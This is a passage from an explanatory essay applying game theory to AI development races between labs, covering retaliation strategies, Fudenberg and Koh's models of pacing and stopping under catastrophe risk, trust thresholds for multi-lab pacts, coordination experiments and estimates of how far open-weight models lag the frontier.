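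The labs can do better by retaliating for a limited time. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a model of firms that can't tell whether they have lost sales to a cheating rival or to a fall in demand. The firms start a price war in either case and continue it just long enough to make cheating unprofitable. In the running example, two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter cheating at δ = 0.9, even with false accusations in one round out of five. The labs then lose 25% of the gains from cooperation instead of 64%.

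A rival that always defects can exploit this leniency each time the lab returns to cooperation. Without false accusations and at δ = 0.9, a lab needs 41% trust if it always forgives after two rounds, about 12% if it forgives only once, and 6% if it never forgives. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise finds that a successful strategy has to recover quickly from mistakes without letting defectors exploit it too much.

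Another solution is to forgive only after the rival has cooperated again. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in the 1980s. Axelrod attributed its success to four qualities: it never defected first, it answered both cooperation and defection in kind, it was not designed to outscore its opponent, and it was not too clever.

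Against a rival that always defects, tit for tat loses no more than permanent retaliation does, so its trust threshold is the same. But it requires more patience, because a lab that cheats can return to mutual cooperation by accepting a payoff of 0 for one round. In the running example, δ must be at least two thirds to deter cheating.

Tit for tat also handles mistakes poorly when both players use it. If one lab defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates in turn, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each averages about 2.5 per round instead of 3 until another mistake changes the pattern.

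*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares ways out of this trap. Generous tit for tat sometimes lets a defection pass, and it does well against players who have not adapted to mistakes. Contrite tit for tat restores cooperation faster when the other players have adapted. A contrite player who defects by accident accepts the retaliation without retaliating in turn, so both players are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake. A lab that released a model without an agreed test could do something similar by admitting the breach and not retaliating when its rival skips one test. This would work only if the rival accepted that the breach was an accident.

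Tit for tat has done worse in later tournaments. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 45,600 tournaments with groups drawn from 195 strategies, using the same payoffs as the running example. No strategy did best in every tournament, and tit for tat was no longer among the leaders. The successful strategies were quick to retaliate in short matches and generous when there were random errors. When people played games in which moves sometimes went wrong, Fudenberg and colleagues found that the successful strategies were similarly lenient and did not retaliate against a first defection.

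Askell and colleagues also see value in some forgiveness, because it can keep a misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust. The right amount depends on how often honest labs will accuse each other by mistake. Clearer agreements would make these mistakes less common, so labs could retaliate more firmly.

### A race that someone can win

The calculations so far assume that each round is much like the last, but many people who worry about an AI race expect it to end when one developer gains a lead that nobody can overcome.

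If the race is equally likely to end this way whatever the labs do, the risk simply lowers the discount factor. Ivaldi and colleagues show this for an innovation that drives a rival out of the market. If δ is 0.98 before counting this risk, a 30% chance per round that the race ends lowers it to 0.69 and puts the trust threshold at 30%. A 50% chance lowers δ to 0.49, which is too low for permanent retaliation to sustain mutual cooperation.

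But the labs' choices will probably affect who wins. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of being the last and the labs discount the future for no other reason, so δ = 0.9. The winner also receives a prize when the race ends. The labs start with even chances, but cheating once raises a lab's chance of winning to 75%. The cheating lab gains 2 immediately and a quarter of the prize on average, while retaliation lowers its payoff by 18 over the rest of the race. Cheating is therefore worthwhile if the prize exceeds 64, about what a lab would earn in 21 rounds of mutual cooperation.

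This assumes that the cheating lab keeps its lead until the end. If its rival could erase the lead in the next round by speeding up too, the prize would have to be above 640 for cheating to be worthwhile. A lab that expects superintelligence to settle everything might value the prize even more highly than that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the final prize is 100, while the largest payoff in any single round is 2.4. A large enough risk of disaster would make the prize, and therefore cheating, less attractive.

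One unusually valuable round can break cooperation, just as an end to the game can. At δ = 0.9, retaliation deters cheating only if the current round is worth no more than nine times a normal one. Labs could therefore cooperate for years on routine releases and stop when one of them thought it was close to a breakthrough.

Cooperation is even harder to sustain when everyone knows which round will be the last. Neither lab has to fear retaliation in that round, so both defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) call this unravelling, though they find that people's early choices don't follow the theory closely. Experiments on AI races usually avoid a known ending. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, gives the race a 20% chance of stopping after each round from the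 fifth onwards.

Labs don't know when the last round will come, but cooperation could still break down. If both could foresee a stage at which each round was 80% likely to be the last, neither would cooperate once they reached it. Cooperating in the round before would then go unrewarded, so cooperation could break down there too, and in earlier rounds for the same reason.

Retaliation may also fail before the race is over if a lab cheats for long enough to gain a lead that protects it. If that lead raises its payoff from a mutual race from 1 to 2.5, the discount factor it needs to cooperate rises from 0.5 to 0.8. At a payoff of 3, retaliation does not hurt it at all. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same problem between firms with unequal costs, because an inefficient firm can do little harm to an efficient one without hurting itself more.

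### A race without an end

In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered the case for a definite endpoint to AI development speculative. It might instead be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another. Companies would still be tempted to cut corners, but their competitors could always retaliate in the next round.

Growth would make cooperation easier in such a race. Ivaldi and colleagues show that when profits grow steadily, future losses weigh more heavily against today's gain. If all the payoffs grew by 20% per round, the minimum discount factor in the running example would fall from 0.5 to 0.42. But a growing market may attract new competitors, which would make future cooperation less valuable.

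Askell and colleagues cite research finding that perpetual races tend to collapse into monopolies of the leading company. A company far in front has less reason to trade safety for speed, so it might be careful without any threat of retaliation. But each lab has a reason to cheat while it is still trying to become that company. Askell and colleagues also warn that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a single round, even if no single breakthrough decided it.

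The repeated-game model is most convincing for commitments that come up often and that rivals can check, such as publishing test results with every new AI system. A lab can withstand one violation by a rival and respond at the next release. The model is much less convincing for an agreement to hold back a system that might decide the race, because there may be no later round in which to respond.

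Each lab also has to consider when its rival expects the race to end. If one lab sees a 10% chance of the race ending each round and the other sees 60%, their discount factors are at most 0.9 and 0.4. The first lab would need only 6% trust to cooperate with a permanent retaliator. But the second has too little to fear from retaliation to cooperate in every round, and if the first lab knows this, it can't expect the second to do so.

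## Races that unfold over time under a risk of disaster

In a repeated game, each round looks much like the one before. An AI race changes as it goes on, because the danger depends on what the labs have already built and on how far safety research has come. Labs can also change speed at any time, without waiting for the next round. In 2026 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models of such a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets labs slow down and later speed up again. *Racing to Ruin* assumes instead that a lab that stops can never restart, and that its rival may be a lab that never stops.

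### A safety line that moves at its own speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two labs each choose a speed between a complete stop and a top speed. The faster a lab goes, the faster its capability grows. Safety, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a steady rate that is below the labs' top speed and that the labs cannot change.

A disaster can happen only while the more capable lab is ahead of safety. During that time it can happen at any moment, and it would end both labs' profits for good. The danger depends on how far ahead of safety that lab is, so if a lab stops advancing while ahead, the danger lasts until safety catches up. Until a disaster happens, a lab earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. Its own capability affects its profits more than its rival's does, so both labs earn more if they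 advance equally.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Racing means going at top speed in every situation. Pacing depends on where the labs stand:

- Level labs on the safety line advance at the speed of safety.
- If one lab is ahead, the other races to catch up. The leader goes as far above the line as it finds worthwhile, then waits.
- Level labs slightly above the line stop until safety arrives. If they are too far above it, waiting costs too much, and both race forever.

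### Three regions of risk

A hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes. At a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, the chance of disaster within a year is about 10%. In this model the hazard can rise as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make an endless race, starting from the safety line, worth as much to a lab as it is under the changing hazard.

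Let α be the rate at which a lab's profits rise with its own capability, and β the rate at which they fall with its rival's. Let g be the speed of safety, with the labs' top speed set to 1. If both labs switch from pacing to racing, each lab's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If the rival will race anyway, racing raises a lab's profit growth by the full (1 − g)α. These two gains are the cutoffs between the regions. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

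| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

The result covers strategies that depend only on the labs' current capabilities and the current level of safety. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium only if neither lab has a reason to deviate from its strategy, whatever the starting position. The discount rate r, at which future profits lose value, must exceed α − β so that profits stay finite. The hazard may jump when the labs cross the safety line, but beyond the line it must not rise at an increasing rate.

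The example's discount rate of 3 and effective hazard of 0.9 put it in the middle region. If two labs are level on the safety line, each gets 0.4 per unit of current profit when both pace forever and 0.345 when both race forever. Both labs therefore prefer pacing together, but racing is also an equilibrium.

To see why, suppose one lab is on the safety line and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so the leader refuses to slow down alone.

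The difference is small, and the leader would gain much more from slowing down if the rival paced after catching up. Slowing down would then be worth 0.370 by the same formulas, so the leader should slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will pace.

Even labs willing to pace will wait only a limited time for safety to catch up. If the hazard were a constant 0.9 above the safety line, two level labs would wait at most 0.12 units of time, over which discounting would reduce the value of later profits by about 31%. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, both would race forever. An agreement to pace may therefore fail if the labs make it too late.

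### What moves the cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience favour pacing, or at least never favour racing. Patience matters only if the hazard rises during the race, which puts the worst danger further in the future.

Faster safety progress makes a race less dangerous, because the labs get ahead of safety more slowly, but it also leaves them less to gain by racing. The second effect is at least as strong as the first. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, so pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not.

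The improvement is limited if the hazard rises in proportion to the gap. With the example's other numbers, racing remains an equilibrium at g = 0.5 as long as the hazard rises by less than about 7.5 per unit of gap. That threshold drops to just under 4.8 at g = 0.9, and it never falls below 4, even when safety advances almost as fast as the labs can.

Letting labs base their choices on each other's past behaviour, as they do when they retaliate in a repeated game, doesn't make permanent pacing sustainable in the low-risk region. But level labs on the safety line race forever in every equilibrium only if they also discount the future heavily, with r plus the effective hazard above (α² + β²)/(α − β). This threshold is 5 in the example, so the discount rate would have to be above 4.5 instead of 3.

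Labs that can respond to past behaviour may also cooperate in ways that are worse for everyone else. Suppose the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and r plus the hazard is below α. Fudenberg and Koh show that the labs can then take turns, with one racing ahead of safety while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, and each keeps to its turn because deviating would set off a permanent race. But taking turns carries a risk of disaster that pacing avoids.

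### The same regions as one-shot games

The three regions closely match games from the earlier sections. Suppose two level labs on the safety line each choose once between pacing forever and racing forever, and neither can react to the other. With a constant hazard and the example's other numbers, the payoffs are as follows.

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock |
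| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 | Stag hunt |

The type of game changes exactly at Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs. In the low-risk region, reassurance is useless because both labs would rather race together than pace together. The middle region is a prisoner's dilemma if the labs can't react to each other. If each can see the other speed up and respond at once, a lab that speeds up gets only the payoff from a two-sided race instead of the payoff from racing against a pacing rival, so both labs can keep pacing.

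The high-risk region is a stag hunt, so it still requires some trust. At a hazard of 1.5, the trust threshold is 49%. This is consistent with the result that only pacing is an equilibrium there. That result rules out an equilibrium in which labs race in every situation, because a lab with a lead would do better to slow down for a while. A lab exactly level with a racing rival can still have reason to race, because it has no lead to use up and slowing down would not make it safer while the rival kept pushing the frontier forward.

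### Hidden models and the longest workable lag

Labs use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far they have progressed. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. The model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when a lab deploys it. The labs start level with each other and are both pacing, and the hazard has an upper limit.

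In the low-risk region, pacing fails however short the lag is. In the high-risk region, pacing can work at any lag, because a lab would not want to run ahead of safety even if its rival never found out. In the region between them, pacing works only up to a maximum lag, provided that the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α, however wide the gap. These results use a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which each strategy has to be optimal only as judged from the start of the game.

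The maximum exists because a lab that races secretly keeps the lead it has built. If the lag is L, its rival discovers the race when the lab is already (1 − g)L ahead. The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up because both labs are now going at top speed.

The example's hazard has no upper limit, so the middle result doesn't apply to it directly. If the hazard is instead constant at 0.9, the maximum lag is 0.61, falling to 0.35 at a hazard of 0.8 and 0.09 at 0.6. The units are arbitrary, but during a lag of 0.61 a secret racer can build models that raise its profits to 84% above the pacing level once it deploys them.

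Trust becomes a problem well before the maximum. Suppose a lab can either race, or pace until it sees its rival race, and it expects its rival to choose between the same two strategies. At a hazard of 0.9, the same payoff formulas then give these thresholds.

| Deployment lag | Extra profit once the secretly built models are deployed | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 42% |
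| 0.2 | 22% | 63% |
| 0.4 | 49% | 87% |
| 0.6 | 82% | Over 99% |

If there were no lag, the threshold would be zero, because a lab that paced while its rival raced would find out immediately and lose nothing. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example to outside evaluators working inside the labs.

### When a stop is permanent

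*Racing to Ruin* instead assumes that the danger comes only from developing the technology, as if disaster strikes when the leader crosses some unknown level of capability. Both labs advance at the same speed until they stop, and a lab that stops can never restart. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose first that each lab immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh show that neither lab then goes past the point where it would stop if its rival did. Until that point, a lab gains by carrying on even if its rival has just stopped. After it, the hazard outweighs the gain from further progress, so each lab can stop knowing that the other will follow.

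This point may come much later than the labs would like. Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.25, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If its rival had stopped, a lab would stop too once the hazard reached α, at about time 2.3. But both labs would be better off stopping together when the hazard reached α − β, at about time 0.56. The chance of disaster is 12% by time 0.56 and 53% by time 2.3.

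This race passes through the three games in turn. Before time 0.56, both labs want to continue, as in a deadlock. From then until time 2.3, they face a prisoner's dilemma. They can't use retaliation to escape it, because a lab that has stopped cannot restart. After time 2.3, they are in a stag hunt.

Even then, the labs may not stop if each is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh let a lab learn of its rival's stop after a random delay that averages 1/ω, so a higher ω means faster detection. They assume a constant hazard λ above α, which makes the game a stag hunt from the start. Racing forever is an equilibrium if ω is below rα/(λ − α + β). With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, that happens when the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. If detection is faster than that, the labs eventually stop in every equilibrium.

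That guarantee doesn't cover how soon the labs stop. Each lab would like the other to stop first, so both may keep going. A separate result limits how far past the stopping point they go on average, and the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. But with these numbers the result applies only if the average delay is below about 0.05.

### Three zones of trust

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that the labs know each other to be rational. Each lab is rational with probability p and otherwise never stops. Trust in this model is therefore a lab's belief that its rival is rational, and a lab can be sure of this without being sure that the rival will stop today. Fudenberg and Koh call the labs that never stop "crazy", but a lab that thought the danger was negligible would behave the same way.

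Five payoffs determine the outcome. The table lists them per unit of current profit, assuming an average delay of 2 (ω = 0.5) and the other values given above.

| Outcome for a lab | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Its rival has stopped, and it races until it finds out | (r + ω) / [r(ω + r + λ − α)] | 5.45 |
| It stops, and its rival stops on finding out | [1 + ω/r] / (ω + r + λ + β) | 3.24 |
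| Both race forever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| It stops, and its rival never does | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |

A lab loses 0.44 (1.18 − 0.74) by stopping if its rival never stops. It has to weigh this loss against what it gains by stopping if the rival is rational, which depends on how the two labs stop.

The two labs might both stop at an agreed moment. Each would then be tempted to keep racing until it had proof that the other had stopped. If the rival is rational, stopping as agreed gains 10 − 5.45, or 4.55, over waiting for proof. If it isn't, stopping as agreed loses 1.18 − 0.74, or 0.44. Stopping as agreed is therefore worthwhile if the odds that the rival is rational, p/(1 − p), are at least 0.44/4.55, or 0.096, which means trust of at least 8.7%. This is the ordinary stag hunt threshold, with R = 10, T = 5.45, P = 1.18 and S = 0.74.

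Alternatively, one lab might stop first and hope that the other follows. If the rival is rational, the lab gains 3.24 − 1.18 compared with racing forever, or 2.07 when calculated from unrounded figures. Stopping first is then worthwhile if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.44/2.07, or 0.211, which means trust of at least 17.4%.

These two thresholds divide trust into three zones:

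- **Low trust, below 8.7%.** Both labs race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain. This is true even if both are in fact rational.
- **Medium trust, from 8.7% to 17.4%.** Rational labs may stop at once, or they may race forever. Each is willing to stop together with the other, but neither will go first.
- **High trust, above 17.4%.** Racing forever is no longer certain in any equilibrium. The chance that two rational labs never stop is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. At 30% trust that is 24%, and at 50% trust it is about 4%.

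The proposition requires λ > α > β and ω at least as large as β. It also assumes that stopping together takes less trust than stopping first. If it takes more, the middle zone disappears, and the threshold for stopping first divides low trust from high. (Fudenberg and Koh also ask for r above α − β, which their own illustration doesn't satisfy, but the payoffs are still finite because the hazard is so high.)

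The thresholds are low because the danger is extreme. If a unit of time is a year, a hazard of 1 gives a 63% chance of disaster in one year of racing. At a hazard of 0.6, which still gives a 45% chance of disaster per year, labs race forever in every equilibrium unless trust is above 38%.

### How faster detection can hurt, then help

Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner, so a lab needs less trust to do it. But a lab also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so labs need more trust to keep an agreement to stop together.

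| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.2 | 32.8% | 6.0% |

Two labs with odds of 0.09, or about 8.3% trust, can agree to stop together when the average delay is 4. Once the delay falls below about 2.3 (ω = 0.43), the agreement fails because each lab would rather wait for proof. Neither trusts the other enough to stop first, so both race until disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 (ω = 1.79).

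At that point, one lab can again stop and have the other follow, but the agreement to stop together still fails. The protection is also weak at first. With an average delay of 0.2, two rational labs at this level of trust could still have up to a 50% chance of never stopping. Instant detection would lower that maximum only to 30%, and with trust below 4.7%, even instant detection would not help.

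Better monitoring could therefore make things worse if it let labs check on each other just fast enough to encourage waiting. This seems to conflict with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a shorter lag always makes pacing easier. The results differ because a lab that paces can speed up again if its rival races, whereas a lab that has stopped for good can only hope that its rival stops too. The warning applies most to irreversible steps, such as dismantling a data centre or dissolving a research team, and much less to a pause that a lab can end the next day.

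Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider races in which labs can restart after stopping. Threats to restart could help labs stop earlier than they otherwise would, but could also prolong the race.

They also consider a danger that remains after both labs have stopped. Each lab bears the existing danger whether or not it stops, so it compares the gain from further progress with how fast the danger is growing. In the earlier example, progress brings a gain of 0.5 and the danger grows at a rate of 0.4, so by their formula the labs would never stop, however great the danger became. Labs already in great danger have less future profit to protect, so they may care less about increasing the danger.

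### How far the assumptions hold

In both papers, the labs have the same profit function and the same top speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows one lab to start ahead, and a large lead can prevent cooperation in the middle region. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the safety line will wait for its rival only if its lead is below about 0.29, the point at which its profits are about 2.4 times its rival's. With a larger lead, it prefers to race forever, even though the rival would pace after catching up. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader waits however large its lead is.

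A follower could also become more dangerous during an agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a trailing rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but less than six after two years of compliance. Monitoring can support the agreement until about 19 months in, or about 26 if both sides also do extra safety research. The labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace indefinitely partly because their top speed never rises.

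Adding labs also changes the incentives. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the leader's capability creates danger, so a second lab at the same level adds none. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that every lab's research adds to the danger and that each lab considers only its own share of the harm. In this model, three racing labs complete the final stage of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common limit on their research.

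The labs in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers also know the hazard, which nobody does in reality. Uncertainty can weaken the deterrent even if the average estimate stays the same. Suppose a lab in the first example thinks there is an 80% chance that racing is harmless and a 20% chance that the hazard is 4.5. The average is still 0.9, but it deters the lab only as much as a known hazard of 0.32, because most of the value of racing comes from the case in which it is harmless. That is low enough to move the lab from the middle region to the one where racing is the only equilibrium.

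The assumption that labs cannot speed up safety is probably the least realistic. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) lets a lab divide its computing power between serving customers, building more capable models and doing safety research. A lab that puts all of it into safety research can halve the danger of its later models about every 2.9 months. Gan takes the model's figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

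If a pause frees computing power for safety research, g rises while the labs cooperate, and pacing is more attractive than Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs suggest. Safety work done without slowing down may achieve much less. In Gan's model, requiring three racing labs to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the common limit on research lowers it to about 4%.

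A pause might also lower g. If Amodei is right that researchers learn less about alignment from weaker models, safety research would advance more slowly once labs stopped building stronger ones, and a pause would achieve less than its length suggests. Slower development would still give researchers some stronger models to learn from, so this objection weakens the case for pacing less than the case for a long pause.

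## Cooperation among more than two labs

A pact to slow down might need five or ten members, and each would have to trust all the others at once. Suppose n labs play the stag hunt with T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in which a lab with one rival needs 50% trust. With several rivals, the trust a lab needs in each one depends on how many can defect before the pact fails.

### When one defector spoils everything

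In the strictest case, a lab gets R or T only if every rival cooperates, and S or P if even one defects. The 50% threshold then applies to the probability that all n − 1 rivals cooperate. If the lab gives each rival the same probability p of cooperating and thinks that they decide independently, this probability is pⁿ⁻¹. Cooperating is the better choice if

pⁿ⁻¹ > p*, or p > (p*)^(1/(n − 1))

With five labs, p has to be above the fourth root of 0.5, which is 84%. With ten labs, it has to be above the ninth root of 0.5, which is 93%. The table also includes the thresholds from the earlier example, which were one third for minimum safety standards and 83% for a pause.

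| Threshold with one rival | Three labs | Five labs | Ten labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (minimum standards) | 58% | 76% | 89% |
| 50% | 71% | 84% | 93% |
| 83% (pause) | 91% | 96% | 98% |

A lab that gives each rival an 80% chance of cooperating would join a two-lab pact, where the threshold is 50%. With four such rivals, the chance that they all cooperate is 41%, and with nine it is 13%.

The chance that every lab cooperates depends most on the least trusted member. Suppose a lab is 95% sure that each of three rivals will cooperate and 55% sure of a fourth. The chance that all four cooperate is 47%, just too low for the lab to cooperate itself. Raising its trust in the fourth rival from 55% to 60% would be enough to change that, but becoming certain of one of the other three would not.

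Real labs' decisions are probably linked, because the labs read the same research and face many of the same regulators. Evidence that persuades one to slow down may persuade the others too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that shared influences like these lead all the rivals to make the same choice, and that otherwise each decides independently. With five labs, the chance that all four rivals cooperate is then 0.5p + 0.5p⁴, and the trust required in each falls from 84% to 72%. With ten labs, it falls from 93% to 82%. If the rivals always chose alike, 50% would be enough for any number of labs. Linked decisions also make the rivals more likely to defect together, but that is no worse for the pact than one defection, which is enough to ruin it.

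### The minimum-effort experiments

The best-known test of this case is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest choice in the group, minus $0.10 times their own choice. Choosing 1 therefore guaranteed $0.70. Choosing 7 earned $1.30 if everyone else did the same, but only $0.10 if anyone chose 1.

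Of those two options, 7 is the better choice only if the player sees more than a 50% chance that all the others will choose it. In a group of 15, that means being about 95% sure of each of the other 14. All seven groups of 14 to 16 players had fallen to the lowest level after the third round, while 12 of the 14 pairs who stayed together reached the highest.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combines these results with those of later studies. The table shows the lowest choice in each group by the fifth round.

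| Group size | Groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or more | 14 | 0% | 100% |

The sharp fall between two players and three is bad news for the labs, since even a pact limited to the leaders would probably have at least three members. In a pair, a player who has chosen the lower number can raise the minimum alone. In larger groups, several players may share the lowest choice, and none of them gains by being the first to raise their number.

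Devetag and Ortmann are more optimistic in *When and Why?* (2006), a survey of such experiments. They conclude that coordination failures are likely to be the exception, because researchers have found many ways to prevent them. Players do better when they can send messages, when the safe option is less attractive and when they keep the same partners. In the original experiment, pairs who changed partners at random failed to coordinate. Labs can talk and deal with the same rivals repeatedly, so they should do better than strangers who can't communicate. But Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate.

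Successful coordination doesn't always last, either. When Van Huyck and colleagues removed the penalty for choosing a higher number than the rest of the group, players quickly moved to the highest number. When the researchers restored it, players fell back to the lowest. Similarly, labs' good record on easy precautions may be weak evidence that they would keep to a demanding one.

Weber found a way to build large groups that cooperate. Each group started with two players and added others on a schedule that everyone knew, until it had 12. When the newcomers had seen the group's earlier results, several groups stayed above the lowest level, and some stayed at the highest. Every group ended at the lowest level if its newcomers had not seen those results or if it had started with 12 players.

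By analogy, two labs could start a pact and admit others once it had a public record. Unlike Weber's newcomers, who waited for their turn, labs outside a pact would keep developing AI. Group size may also have a different effect in a race. In simulated AI races between language models, *Humans Are More Diverse* found no steady rise in unsafe play as the number of players grew from three to five.

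### When a large enough group will do

A pact may survive a few defectors if they are too weak to threaten the others. Suppose a lab's payoffs are as before, except that it gets R or T as long as some minimum number of rivals cooperate. The 50% threshold then applies to the chance that at least that many rivals cooperate.

| Size of pact | Rivals that must cooperate | Trust needed in each |
|---|---|---|
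| Five labs | All 4 | 84% |
| Five labs | 3 of 4 | 61% |
| Five labs | 2 of 4 | 39% |
| Ten labs | All 9 | 93% |
| Ten labs | 8 of 9 | 82% |
| Ten labs | 7 of 9 | 71% |

Tolerating one defector therefore helps a five-lab pact more than correlation did in the earlier example. If all the rivals chose alike, the trust needed would be 50% in every row. Correlation would thus lower the trust needed when three of the four rivals must cooperate, but raise it when two are enough.

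Kalai and Kalai (2023), in *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, call the number of players needed to adopt and sustain an equilibrium its "critical mass". In a five-lab pact where a lab benefits from cooperating only if at least three of its four rivals do, the critical mass is four, because once four labs cooperate, the fifth does better by joining them.

Experiments suggest that this difference matters to people. In 1991 van Huyck and colleagues ran a version in which payoffs depended on the group's median choice, so one careless player could not drag everyone's payoff down. Groups of nine stayed close to the median of their first round instead of falling to the lowest choice. Devetag and Ortmann warn that the payoffs also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the median. They also describe a later experiment that varied both group size and how many low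 choices it took to reduce everyone's payoff. Players' first choices responded more to the number of low choices required than to group size.

The calculation ignores free riding. It assumes that R is greater than T, so no lab wants to defect while the pact is holding, but a lab might prefer to let the others make the sacrifice. Suppose a successful pact is worth 10 to every lab, including those outside it, and caution lowers a lab's own payoff by 3. A lab then gains by cooperating only if there is more than a 30% chance that its choice will decide whether the pact succeeds.

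If all five labs must cooperate, a lab's choice changes the outcome only when the other four cooperate, so it needs 74% trust in each of them to cooperate itself. If four are enough, its choice changes the outcome only when exactly three of the others cooperate, and it cooperates if its trust in each is between 55% and 90%. Above 90%, it doesn't cooperate because it expects the other four to do so.

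Which case fits AI depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes entirely from the most advanced model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, any lab able to take the lead can make the pact fail. If every lab's research adds to the danger, as Gan assumes, each lab that slows down reduces it. Either way, a lab that is far behind can stay out of the pact for a while without doing much harm.

### How long a lead lasts

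The leading labs can slow down without being overtaken only for as long as their lead over outsiders lasts. Suppose they are four months ahead and the outsiders keep advancing at the leaders' former pace. If the leaders stop, the outsiders catch up in four months. If the leaders go at half speed, the outsiders catch up in eight months, during which the leaders make four months' worth of progress. Either way, the leaders gain four extra months for safety work, though going at half speed spreads that time over a longer period.

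This changes if the outsiders are slower. If they work at three quarters of the leaders' old pace, they catch up after 5.3 months of a full stop, or after 16 months if the leaders go at half speed. Half speed gives the leaders eight extra months because the gap closes slowly. If the outsiders work at half the old pace, they would never catch leaders who went at half speed.

Most estimates of the real lead concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

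Other estimates are longer, partly because they measure different skills. Epoch AI's running list of estimates, *Open-weight models*, gives an average lag of four months on a general index in May 2026, but six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind across a range of abilities.

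*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests probably better predict how it will do on new work.

The estimated lag also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that, so a few weeks can increase it by half even if nobody releases anything. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A pact would depend on the gap between labs' best internal models, which outsiders cannot see.

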